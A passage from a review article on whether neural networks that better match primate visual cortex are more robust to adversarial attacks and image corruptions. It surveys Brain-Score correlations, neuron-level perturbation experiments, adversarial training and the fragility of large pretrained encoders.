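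Networks that explained more of the variance in V1 also tended to be more accurate under attack (r = 0.85). A linear relation with V1 predictivity accounted for 72% of the variation in accuracy between these networks (r² = 0.72).

The three adversarially trained networks contribute a lot to this figure. The attacks hardly affected them, and they explained more V1 variance than any of the other 27. Without them, the correlation was 0.73, which accounts for 53% of the variation. That is still strong, but the estimate is uncertain with only 27 networks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.87, even if every network counts as an independent case.

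With perturbations four times as large, the correlation over all 30 networks was 0.82. Most ordinary networks had little accuracy left at that size, so this figure probably depends even more on the three adversarially trained networks.

### 118 networks and 106 benchmarks

Hoak and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025. They started with the 434 models that had results on Brain-Score, of which 197 were available. They removed 72 that failed to load or didn't work with ImageNet's categories, and the seven VOne models that AutoAttack couldn't run on. The remaining 118 included old CNNs, modern transformers and networks pretrained on captioned images.

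They averaged each model's scores separately over neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. Behavioural benchmarks compare a model's answers with people's, while engineering benchmarks measure things like accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images. They then ran AutoAttack with ℓ∞ limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The smallest limit equals the 1/1020 used in 2020 and the largest is four times that, so attack strength can't explain much of the difference between the two results.

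The table puts both studies on the same scale. For Hoak and colleagues, r is the square root of the variance explained, so it gives the size of the correlation but not its sign.

| Measure compared with accuracy under attack | Networks | Size of r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 predictivity, Dapello and colleagues | 30 | 0.85 | 72% |
| The same, without adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 | 53% |
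| Average neural score, Hoak and colleagues | 118 | Up to 0.36 | Up to 13% |
| Average behavioural score | 118 | 0.27, smallest limit only | 7.1% |
| Average engineering score | 118 | Up to 0.52 | Up to 27% |

The neural correlation was statistically significant at all three limits, the engineering correlation at the two smaller limits, and the behavioural correlation only at the smallest. Scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger limits.

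The negative correlations may come from the mix of models. Large networks trained on huge datasets tend to do well on behavioural tests, but without adversarial training they lose most of their accuracy as the attack gets stronger. Most of the networks that stay accurate were adversarially trained, which usually makes a network less accurate on clean images. In such a mix, more human-like behaviour could correlate with less robustness even if neither affected the other.

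### The two studies probably share their V1 data

An average over benchmarks can hide a strong relationship with one of them. Suppose a score averages k benchmarks, each rescaled to have the same spread across models. Its correlation with robustness is

$$r_{\text{average}}=\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\big(1+(k-1)\,\bar c\big)/k}}$$

where r̄ is the benchmarks' mean correlation with robustness and c̄ is their mean correlation with one another. If one benchmark out of ten correlates with robustness at 0.8, the other nine don't correlate with it at all, and the ten are unrelated to one another, r̄ is 0.08 and the average score correlates at only 0.25. It would then account for 6% of the variation in robustness, while the one useful benchmark accounts for 64%.

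Hoak and colleagues found something similar when they examined the 106 benchmarks individually. Correlations with robustness varied widely, but two neural benchmarks stood out because their correlations were strongly positive even at the larger attack limits. Both test how well a model predicts V1 and V2 responses to naturalistic textures.

The V1 benchmark almost certainly uses the recordings from the 2020 comparison. Both papers cite a 2013 study by Freeman, Ziemba and co-workers as their data source, and both use partial least squares regression. Hoak and colleagues don't list the neurons or images behind the benchmark, so the benchmark may include only part of the original set.

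The 2020 result therefore seems to hold up in a population four times as large and under stronger attacks. However, both comparisons use the same recordings, so the second doesn't provide independent evidence about V1. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with other neurons and images, preferably ordinary photographs, to find out whether V1 predictivity in general correlates with robustness.

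### Texture images or a preference for texture?

Besides the V1 and V2 tests, the strong predictors of robustness in Hoak and colleagues' study include tests of shape bias. As the paper describes them, these tests give a higher score to a network that relies on shape when shape and texture conflict, so a positive correlation means that networks relying more on shape were more robust. The paper instead concludes that benchmarks measuring a preference for texture over shape are strong indicators of robustness.

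The V1 and V2 benchmarks use texture images, but they measure only how well a network's activity predicts the neurons' responses, not whether the network favours shape or texture. The results are therefore better described as two separate findings: robust networks tended to favour shape, and they tended to predict early visual responses to textures well.

A reliance on coarse detail could explain both findings. Hoak and colleagues cite work by Subramanian and colleagues that links both shape bias and adversarial robustness to the band of spatial frequencies a network uses. But Piper and colleagues' EVNet variants showed that shape bias alone isn't a reliable measure of robustness.

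Predicting V1 responses to textures also doesn't mean that a network represents textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 CNNs on 5,640 texture photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as striped or bumpy. They described each photograph by the correlations between a network's features, which are similar to the statistics used in models of peripheral vision, and used an algorithm to group the descriptions into 47 clusters. The best network's clusters captured about half of the information in the human categories.

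A network's Brain-Score did not correlate significantly with how well its clusters matched the human categories (−0.23 for the V1 score and −0.17 for the overall neural score). With only 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to reach significance, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

### Other ways to get a correlation

Clean accuracy is an obvious confound, because a network has to recognise an object before it can recognise it under attack. More accurate networks may also predict neurons better for reasons unrelated to robustness. If neural predictivity and accuracy under attack each correlated with clean accuracy at 0.6, and nothing else connected them, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is also the largest correlation Hoak and colleagues found for the average neural score. They don't report a correlation that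 controls for clean accuracy.

Weak networks may seriously distort the correlation in this sample. Nine of the 118 networks appear, from their names, to have been trained on small parts of ImageNet. They probably recognise few clean images and even fewer attacked ones. If they also predict neurons poorly, they could produce a positive correlation that is weak evidence about the robustness of competent networks.

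To account for clean accuracy, Dapello and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, and the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94. This makes it unlikely that their result simply reflects better networks doing better at everything. But dividing also moves the three adversarially trained networks further from the rest, because they have lower clean accuracy and lose little of it under attack. Some of the rise may therefore come from those three networks.

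Related networks are another problem. The 118 models include nine versions of ReAlnet, the network that learned from human EEG, and six sizes of one family of ResNets. If n networks resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine networks with ρ = 0.9 count as only 1.1. The usual significance tests treat them as nine separate cases, so they make weak correlations look more certain than they are. The 2020 sample has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it includes several versions of the same architectures.

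A correlation usually shrinks when the sample covers a narrower range of scores, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Removing the three adversarially trained networks from the 2020 comparison removed the highest V1 scores. If this reduced the spread of scores by about a third, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.73. The drop therefore doesn't show that the relationship is weaker among ordinary networks.

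Strong attacks would also narrow the range of accuracies, so both studies used weak ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about robustness at the 4/255 or 8/255 limits that are common elsewhere.

Some benchmarks also partly measure robustness, which is what they are supposed to predict. Brain-Score's engineering benchmarks include tests on images with reduced contrast and other distortions, and some behavioural benchmarks test people and models on altered images. A network that does well on these may also resist small adversarial attacks, so the 27% for engineering scores is partly a correlation between different kinds of robustness and shouldn't count as evidence that resembling the brain helps.

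Testing 106 benchmarks at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five significant correlations by chance at each attack limit, which is a good reason to distrust an unexpected one. This is less of a concern for the V1 texture benchmark, because the 2020 result had already given reason to expect a correlation there.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

Both comparisons measured robustness only against attacks. Their results may not hold for noise, fog or new collections of photographs, since Taori and colleagues found that models with one kind of robustness often lack another.

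In the 2020 data, models that predicted V1 better were not always more robust to image corruptions. Adversarially trained ResNet50s were the best predictors of V1 in the sample, but the one that Dapello and colleagues tested on corrupted images did worse than an ordinary ResNet50.

Jang and Tong's networks trained on strongly blurred images fit the hypothesis better, since they improved at both predicting V1 responses and recognizing corrupted images. But blur training could have caused each improvement separately.

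For natural shifts, Hoak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, which found that models whose representations aligned more closely with those of humans were more robust to distribution shifts and on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. But a network could organise images as people do without predicting the activity of V1 or IT neurons especially well.

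### Changing the score while keeping the answers

A correlation would be more convincing if raising a network's neural predictivity also made it more robust. VOneNets come closest to testing this, and the results are mixed. The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the V1 variance, about as much as the adversarially trained networks. But removing its noise hardly changes this figure while eliminating most of the protection against attacks. So a network can match V1 about as well as the robust networks do and still be fragile.

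In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed how well a trained network predicted IT neurons while keeping its outputs nearly fixed. They could do this because a network with millions of weights can produce almost the same outputs with many different settings of those weights.

Their method starts with a trained network f with weights θ₀ and measures how far a changed network's outputs have drifted from the original's:

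$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big],\qquad \mathcal L(\theta_0+\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here δ is a small change to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of 𝓛. H has a large eigenvalue λ for each direction in which a small step changes the outputs a lot, and an eigenvalue near zero for each direction in which the outputs barely change. The procedure then repeats the following steps:

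1. Compute the gradient of the quantity to raise or lower, in this case the accuracy with which a linear readout predicts the IT recordings.
2. Multiply the part of the gradient along each eigenvector of H by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where μ sets how flat a direction has to be.
3. Move the weights a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Train the network briefly to bring its outputs back to the original ones.

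Step 2 keeps 99% of the gradient in that direction when λ = μ/100 and about 1% when λ = 100μ, so the weights move mostly in directions that the outputs don't depend on.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect with Brain-Score's test of IT predictivity, which uses 168 recording sites and 3,200 images of objects. They steered the IT score of the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer, up and down. The score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, although the model's answers stayed the same on at least 94% of images. Seven architectures tested in the same way differed by only 0.074 from lowest to highest. Steering the IT score left the predictivity of V1, V2 and V4 essentially unchanged.

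Some of the top model's 0.10 range comes from fitting the particular sites and images used for steering. On sites and images not used for steering, its range was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. That is still large for a leaderboard on which models score so close together. A smaller transformer, the lowest scorer of the seven, moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images.

A higher neural-prediction score may reflect information that plays no part in recognition. A classifier uses only some of the information in its hidden layers. If a few hidden units carry information that the output layer ignores, training can change them without affecting the network's answers, while the regression that predicts neurons can still use them.

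These networks could provide a good test of whether predictivity affects robustness, but Huang and colleagues report no attacks or corruption tests on them. Keeping the outputs fixed on clean images doesn't keep them fixed under attack, because a gradient attack depends on how quickly the outputs change when the pixels change, and this can differ between networks that give a photograph identical scores. If the versions with raised and lowered IT scores were equally accurate under AutoAttack, that would be strong evidence that the IT score itself has little to do with adversarial robustness.

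Another of their experiments partly answers the question for natural shifts. They made a small vision transformer's internal representation as different as possible from the original, measured by CKA, instead of steering it towards neurons. The representation ended up less similar to the original than an untrained transformer's, but top-1 ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one per cent, and the losses on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were small but consistent. A network's representation can therefore change greatly without much effect on how well it handles these shifts.

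### How well do neural scores separate models?

A correlation between neural scores and robustness means little unless differences in the scores reflect real differences between models. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that many models' scores were too close to distinguish reliably. They compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short video clips. They counted a model as equivalent to the best one for a brain region if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten people.

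Most regions had several equivalent models, often with very different architectures and training. The criterion for equivalence may be too generous, because some people's scans are probably harder for every model to predict, which widens the interval even if one model always beats another. Comparing the models person by person could distinguish some of them.

In almost every brain region, the best models used with linear regression predicted a person's activity at least as well as another person's activity did. Once models reach that level, a higher score is hard to interpret as greater similarity to the brain. Scores based on the similarities between images didn't saturate in the same way.

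Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test that also compares a model layer with other brain regions. For example, one person's V1 activity might match another person's V1, V2 and V4 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A model layer with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 matches V1 equally well, but the two sets of scores, or profiles, correlate at −0.5, so the layer doesn't relate to the rest of the visual system as V1 does. The measured profiles were very consistent across people, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Nobody in these comparisons appears to have checked whether models that pass the stricter test are also more robust.

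Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used eight people's fMRI responses to 515 photographs to compare pretrained networks with randomly initialised copies. In some cases, the two predicted responses in early and intermediate visual areas about equally well. An untrained network can't recognise objects, so a network can match a trained one's predictivity without having robust recognition.

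The two kinds of network recovered different parts of the brain's response. Nakamura and colleagues first identified the patterns of activity across a region that one set of repeated scans could reliably predict in another. They then checked which of these patterns each network's predictions contained. On average, the three leading patterns carried 88.6% of the total weight, so a network could miss many of the weaker patterns and still score fairly well overall.

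Correcting for noise in the recordings adds another uncertainty, because researchers must estimate the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show that the common estimators underestimate this ceiling under various conditions. One, for example, treats stable differences between people as noise. If a model's raw correlation is 0.5 and the true ceiling is 0.8, its corrected score should be 0.63, but an estimated ceiling of 0.7 would raise it to 0.71.

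Dividing every model's score on a benchmark by the same ceiling doesn't change the models' ranking or the correlation with robustness, so an error in the ceiling should have little effect on the 2020 result. An average over many benchmarks is more sensitive to such errors, because a ceiling that is too low enlarges the differences between models on that benchmark and gives it more influence on the average.

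### Predicting neurons on unfamiliar images

People's robustness matters most on images unlike those they usually see, but neural predictivity is normally measured on images like those used to fit the regression. Madan and colleagues used their recordings from macaque IT to measure predictivity on images unlike those used for fitting. In one test, they held out the highest-contrast quarter of the images for each recording session and fitted the regression on the rest. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature, and repeated the tests with features from eight pretrained networks.

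Predictivity fell in every case. The models explained 20% to 66% as much variance as they did on a random selection of held-out images, and their correlations were about 45% to 81% as high. The largest drop was for a vision transformer on highly saturated images, and the smallest was for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on images with a high colour temperature.

These changes were mild, since the held-out images were ordinary photographs from the same collection, with no added noise or adversarial perturbations. Predictivity still fell as the distance between a test image and the most similar images used for fitting increased (rank correlation −0.45).

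The fall could have two causes. The network's features may respond differently from IT neurons when contrast or colour changes, which would be a real mismatch with the brain. Or the features may contain the right information, but the regression learned weights that work only for the range of images used to fit it. Refitting the regression with some high-contrast images and testing it on others would help separate these explanations, because the fall should persist only if the mismatch is real. A similar test with noisy and adversarial images would measure something closer to shared robustness than the current scores do, but it would require recording neurons' responses to those images.

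## How robust are the neurons themselves, and does robust training make networks brain-like?

Training a network to copy neural activity makes sense as a route to robustness only if that activity changes little when an image changes slightly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this by showing a macaque images perturbed to disrupt its own IT neurons. (This is not the Guo of the EEG study.)

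### Attacking neurons in a living monkey

Projected gradient descent needs gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a monkey's neuron. Guo and colleagues therefore attacked a stand-in, an adversarially trained ResNet50 with a linear readout that predicted the responses of 21 recording sites in IT. They improved it over six days of recording:

1. For each site and photograph, run projected gradient descent on the stand-in to find the perturbation that most raises or lowers the predicted response.
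2. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, in shuffled order, and count the spikes.
3. Retrain the stand-in on the recorded responses.
4. Repeat the next day with new photographs.

They defined the sensitivity of site i to perturbations of size ε as

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

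where r_i(x) is the site's response to image x and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to clean images. If σ_i is 40 spikes per second and a perturbation raises the response from 60 to 80, the sensitivity for that image is 0.5. Dividing by σ_i puts neurons and artificial units on the same scale.

A neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same, and a plain average of absolute differences would count this noise as sensitivity. Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the stand-in had predicted and negative if it didn't, so random changes tended to cancel out.

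For comparison, they ran white-box attacks on units just before the output layer of three networks. Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in the two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The measured sensitivity of the neurons is also a lower bound, because the stand-in is imperfect. At ε = 1, the perturbations' effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the stand-in improved.

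A perturbation of this size is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.73. Fifty people saw pairs of images in quick succession and judged whether the two were identical. They detected the perturbation with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Slightly larger perturbations could override a site's preference for certain categories. Across 17 sites, it took an average ε of 4.0 to make a site respond to an image from a non-preferred category as strongly as to its preferred images. The paper's discussion emphasises a limit of 2.5, which was enough for one example site. At ε = 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, though the images usually didn't look like those categories.

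The recordings cover few sites, apparently in a single monkey, but they are direct evidence against the assumption that individual IT neurons ignore perturbations too small for people to see.

### Can sensitive neurons support robust perception?

Guo and colleagues describe an "apparent paradox" in which primate vision seems robust although its neurons are not especially robust. They suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than it looks, or that an unknown mechanism may correct the neurons' errors across the IT population or in a later brain area.

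Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that the paradox depends on IT having a sparse code, in which a few active neurons signal an object's category. They assume the perturbations didn't fool the monkey, in which case the category must be encoded across many neurons. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

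Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons, and a small perturbation can shift any one neuron's response by one unit. If it affects only that neuron, the average moves by 0.01. An attacker who targets the average directly can move it further. If each neuron is sensitive to a different, unrelated pattern of pixel changes, a perturbation of the same size can move the average by 1/√100, or 0.1. If all the neurons are sensitive to the same pattern, it can move the average by a full unit. Conversely, a decision based on a tiny difference between two neurons' responses can be fragile even if each neuron is robust.

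The robustness of perception therefore depends on how sensitivities align across neurons, which measurements of one site at a time don't show. But Lonnqvist and colleagues assumed without evidence that the monkey wasn't fooled, since it only had to keep its gaze fixed and never reported what it saw. The test with people gives their assumption some support at ε = 1, because images that look identical are unlikely to look like different objects. However, those perturbations targeted single neural sites in a monkey, not anyone's decision about the object.

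An attacker can also affect information encoded across a population of neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from single sites to IT populations, again using an adversarially trained ResNet50 to model the neurons. Guo and colleagues propose an experiment that is still missing, in which an attack improves each round by using measurements of what the observer reports.

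The comment raises doubts about neural-data regularization. Recordings from a few hundred neurons may not capture robustness that comes from the joint activity of a large population. If robustness instead came from individual IT neurons, copying them would offer no obvious advantage over adversarial training, which already produces units at least as robust.

### Adversarial training brings networks closer to V1

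The link between neural match and robustness could also work in reverse, with robust training making a network more like the brain. The best evidence comes from Kong and colleagues, who used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two macaques. Their study provides the independent check that the 2020 comparison of 30 networks lacked, because it used different neurons and its images included natural scenes.

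The comparison covered 40 networks, 14 of which were trained in some way for adversarial robustness. The frequency score in the table measures how closely the spatial frequencies that a network's units prefer match those that V1 neurons prefer.

| Measures compared across 40 networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack and V1 predictivity | 0.77 |
| Accuracy under attack and frequency score | 0.54 |
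| Frequency score and V1 predictivity | 0.66 |
| Accuracy under attack and eigenspectrum exponent | 0.36 |

The mix of networks could produce much of the first correlation. If the 14 robust networks scored three standard deviations higher than the other 26 on both measures, and the two measures were unrelated within each group, the overall correlation would still be about 0.67.

Comparing two versions of the same architecture avoids this problem. Adversarially trained ResNet50 and ResNet18 both predicted V1 responses significantly better than the ordinary versions. Their frequency scores were also higher (0.817 vs. 0.763 for ResNet50 and 0.790 vs. 0.771 for ResNet18). These differences are modest, and even the robust networks had far more units tuned to very fine detail than V1 does.

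The eigenspectrum describes how a population's activity is spread over different patterns. Principal component analysis finds the pattern of joint activity that varies most across images, then the next, and so on. In V1, the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

The hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the variance of the first when α = 1 and a tenth when α = 0.5, so at the lower α more of the population's activity reflects fine distinctions between images. A theory by Stringer and co-workers predicts that if α is below 1, tiny changes in an image can cause arbitrarily large changes in the response.

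Kong and colleagues found an exponent of about 1 in macaque V1, as Stringer's group had in mice, though 166 neurons are too few to be sure. Adversarial training raised the exponents of both ResNets across their layers, but they stayed well below 1. Across all 40 networks, the exponent was only weakly linked to robustness, and the link depended on the regression method used to choose which layer to measure. The exponent may therefore be a side effect of robust training rather than the main cause of robustness. However, Kong and colleagues cite work in which penalising exponents other than 1 made small networks more robust on handwritten digits.

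### Equal predictions, unequal control

Two models can predict neural responses to ordinary photographs equally well but respond very differently to small changes in those photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* using encoding models, each a pretrained network with a linear readout that predicts brain activity. They fitted the readouts to fMRI responses from four people in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes.

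The 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ResNet50s had similar predictive accuracy. But targeted perturbations with an ℓ2 limit of 5, which pilot tests suggested people couldn't detect, changed the standard models' predictions much more than the robust models'. Perturbations computed on one standard model had little effect on the others, so the models were sensitive to different patterns of pixels. Perturbations computed on robust models transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger changes, the robust models' perturbations for the face area made images look either more or less like faces, while those from standard models still looked like noise.

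The study didn't measure brain responses to these perturbed images, so it doesn't establish that the robust models' sensitivities are brain-like. It assumes that brain responses should hardly change when a perturbation is invisible, but Guo and colleagues' recordings suggest that this is only partly true.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one as models of neural responses in two macaques. They fitted both models to responses to 800 photographs, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version predicted to suppress a recording site's activity to one predicted to strongly increase it.

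The intended and measured responses correlated on average at 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and at 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. These results come from the five most reliable sites in each monkey, all in face-selective parts of IT.

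A larger experiment, reported in a conference abstract (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*), supports the same conclusion. It used recordings from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques, with ten pretrained networks as models. Most of the networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently.

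*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a model that predicts neural responses well can be poor at controlling them. Fine detail varies little across natural images, so a regression can give it the wrong weight without losing much accuracy. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which has a weight of 1 and a variance of 100. A fitted model gets that weight right but also gives a weight of 3 to an independent fine feature with a variance of 0.01. The mistake adds an error variance of only 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, less than 0.1% of the variance in the neuron's response.

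However, an image change chosen with the model to drive the neuron follows the model's weights, (1, 3), so most of it goes into the fine feature. For a change of length 1, the model predicts an increase of √10, or about 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only 1/√10, or about 0.32. Adversarial training should reduce this error because it penalizes reliance on faint detail.

### Do robust networks make decisions like monkeys and people?

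A network that gives better control of neurons doesn't necessarily make decisions like a monkey's. Two observers may both recognise nine dogs out of ten but find different dogs hard to tell from cats. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared the information that monkeys and networks could use to classify objects.

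For each pair of categories, they found the weighted sum of neural or network-unit responses that best separated the two. Its value for an image, the decision variable, shows how strongly the responses favour one category over the other. They then correlated two observers' decision variables across images of the same category and corrected for noise. The neural data came from V4 and IT in two macaques that passively viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, so the "decisions" are decoded from neural activity and are not the monkeys' own choices.

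The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 standard ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks correlated at 0.69 with one another but were no more similar to the monkeys than the standard networks were. Among the standard networks, the more accurate ones were less similar to the monkeys (r = −0.70).

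This doesn't contradict the control experiments, because they tested how neurons respond to small, deliberate changes to a photograph, while Qian and colleagues compared how whole sets of photographs are arranged between two categories. Adversarial training constrains responses to small changes much more directly than it constrains that arrangement. The monkey benchmark comes from only two animals, with about 100 neurons each.

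*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how people categorize images that robust classifiers disagree about. The study used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, which kept between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. For each pair, it searched for images that one classifier confidently assigned to one category and the other to a different one, such as a lion and a race car. An image generator produced the candidates, and the search used only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 images.

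Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design largely fixes the classifiers' average at about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image always disagree and each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them. Even four very human-like classifiers would give the same average, as long as the search could find images that divided them. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

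The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement did not increase significantly with robustness, but a sample of 17 networks is only large enough to detect a fairly strong relationship, and all of them were already among the most robust available.

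Reznik and colleagues didn't include standard networks, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training made the classifiers more human-like. They cite an earlier study on simpler images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a non-robust one disagreed. Robust training may therefore make networks more human-like without making them match people. It requires stable answers only within a small distance of natural photographs and does little to constrain the boundary between lions and race cars beyond that.

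### Which way does the influence run?

The evidence best supports the claim that robust training affects how well networks match neural data. Kong et al. and Prince et al. each compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain their results. The effect appears in predictions of V1 responses and control of IT neurons, but apparently not in the decision variables in V4 and IT.

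Less evidence supports the claim that a better neural match makes a network robust. Training on IT recordings increased robustness, but not for new object categories. VOneNets predict V1 about equally well with and without noise, yet removing the noise from the design eliminates most of their protection against attacks.

Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on fine detail, which could both make the network harder to attack and bring it closer to V1. Blur training likewise improved both V1 predictivity and robustness without using neural data. If this explanation is right, raising a network's neural score without reducing its reliance on fine detail needn't make it more robust.

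Researchers could test this by training ResNet50s on blurred images until the networks' preferred spatial frequencies match those of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They could then compare how well the networks predict V1 responses, control IT neurons and withstand AutoAttack. If the adversarially trained network still did better on the neural tests, a preference for coarse detail couldn't be the only reason that robust training makes networks more brain-like.

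## Do biological priors still help large pretrained models?

Most of the gains so far come from networks trained on between 50,000 and 1.3 million labelled photographs. Many current vision systems instead start with an encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) calls these encoders visual foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with captions, while the DINO family learns from images alone. Users train a small classifier on the encoder's output or fine-tune the encoder for their task.

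A biological prior is a property that designers build into a network because the brain has it. It should help most with kinds of images that the training data lack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has only 100,000 small and mostly clean training images, the front ends in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* added four points on corrupted images. A huge collection of web photographs already includes many images with grain, blur, haze and heavy compression, so the same prior should add less there. But the collection contains no adversarial perturbations aimed at the finished network, because an attacker can compute those only once the network exists.

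The later EVNet results on ImageNet fit this reasoning. Training with PRIME's random transformations removed most of the front end's gain on corrupted images but little of its gain under weak adversarial attacks.

### Robust to corruptions, fragile under attack

*DINOv3* (2025) compares encoders by training a linear classifier on each one's output. The DINOv3 encoder was the most robust on ImageNet-C and scored 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs of objects.

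*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapts the DINOv3 encoder to detect manipulated images. The heaviest Gaussian noise lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.907 to 0.892. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. A front end that undid all the harm from this noise could therefore raise the score by only 0.015.

A large training set doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares eight pretrained versions of the same vision transformer. The CLIP versions tended to rank lower under Gaussian noise, mainly because of the constants used to centre and rescale pixel values before the first layer. Replacing CLIP's constants with another common set made the models more robust. A V1-like stage in front of CLIP would therefore have to improve robustness more than this small change does.

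Architecture also still affects robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, among CLIP models OpenAI trained on the same data, the two ResNet versions made about 25% more errors on corrupted driving scenes than a large transformer. *PISA* (2026), by contrast, reports that CLIP's ResNet-50 withstands noise better than a smaller transformer, though this rests on visual inspection of their features. The PISA system uses the first convolution of that ResNet-50 as its input stage, so pretraining provides the noise resistance that VOneNets were meant to get from a model of V1.

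Current encoders have almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), an ordinary CLIP transformer classified 61.4% of clean images correctly, averaged over eight datasets. When the images were perturbed with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on all eight.

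Systems built on such an encoder are also vulnerable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through CLIP. At the same limit, its COCO captioning score fell from 121.3 to 12.9, and its score on questions about text in images fell from 42.9 to 6.2. DINOv2 is no safer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses encoders to judge how similar images look, and attacks reduced DINOv2's accuracy to practically zero. An adversarially fine-tuned version kept 1% to 35% accuracy, depending on the test.

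This leaves plenty of room for a biological defence. But VOneNets and EVNets also lost nearly all their accuracy at 4/255.

### What researchers have tested directly

No published study appears to have tested the robustness of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a V1-like front end, divisive normalization or neural-data fine-tuning. The work on foveated token selection tested attacks, but on a much smaller transformer and only 100 ImageNet categories.

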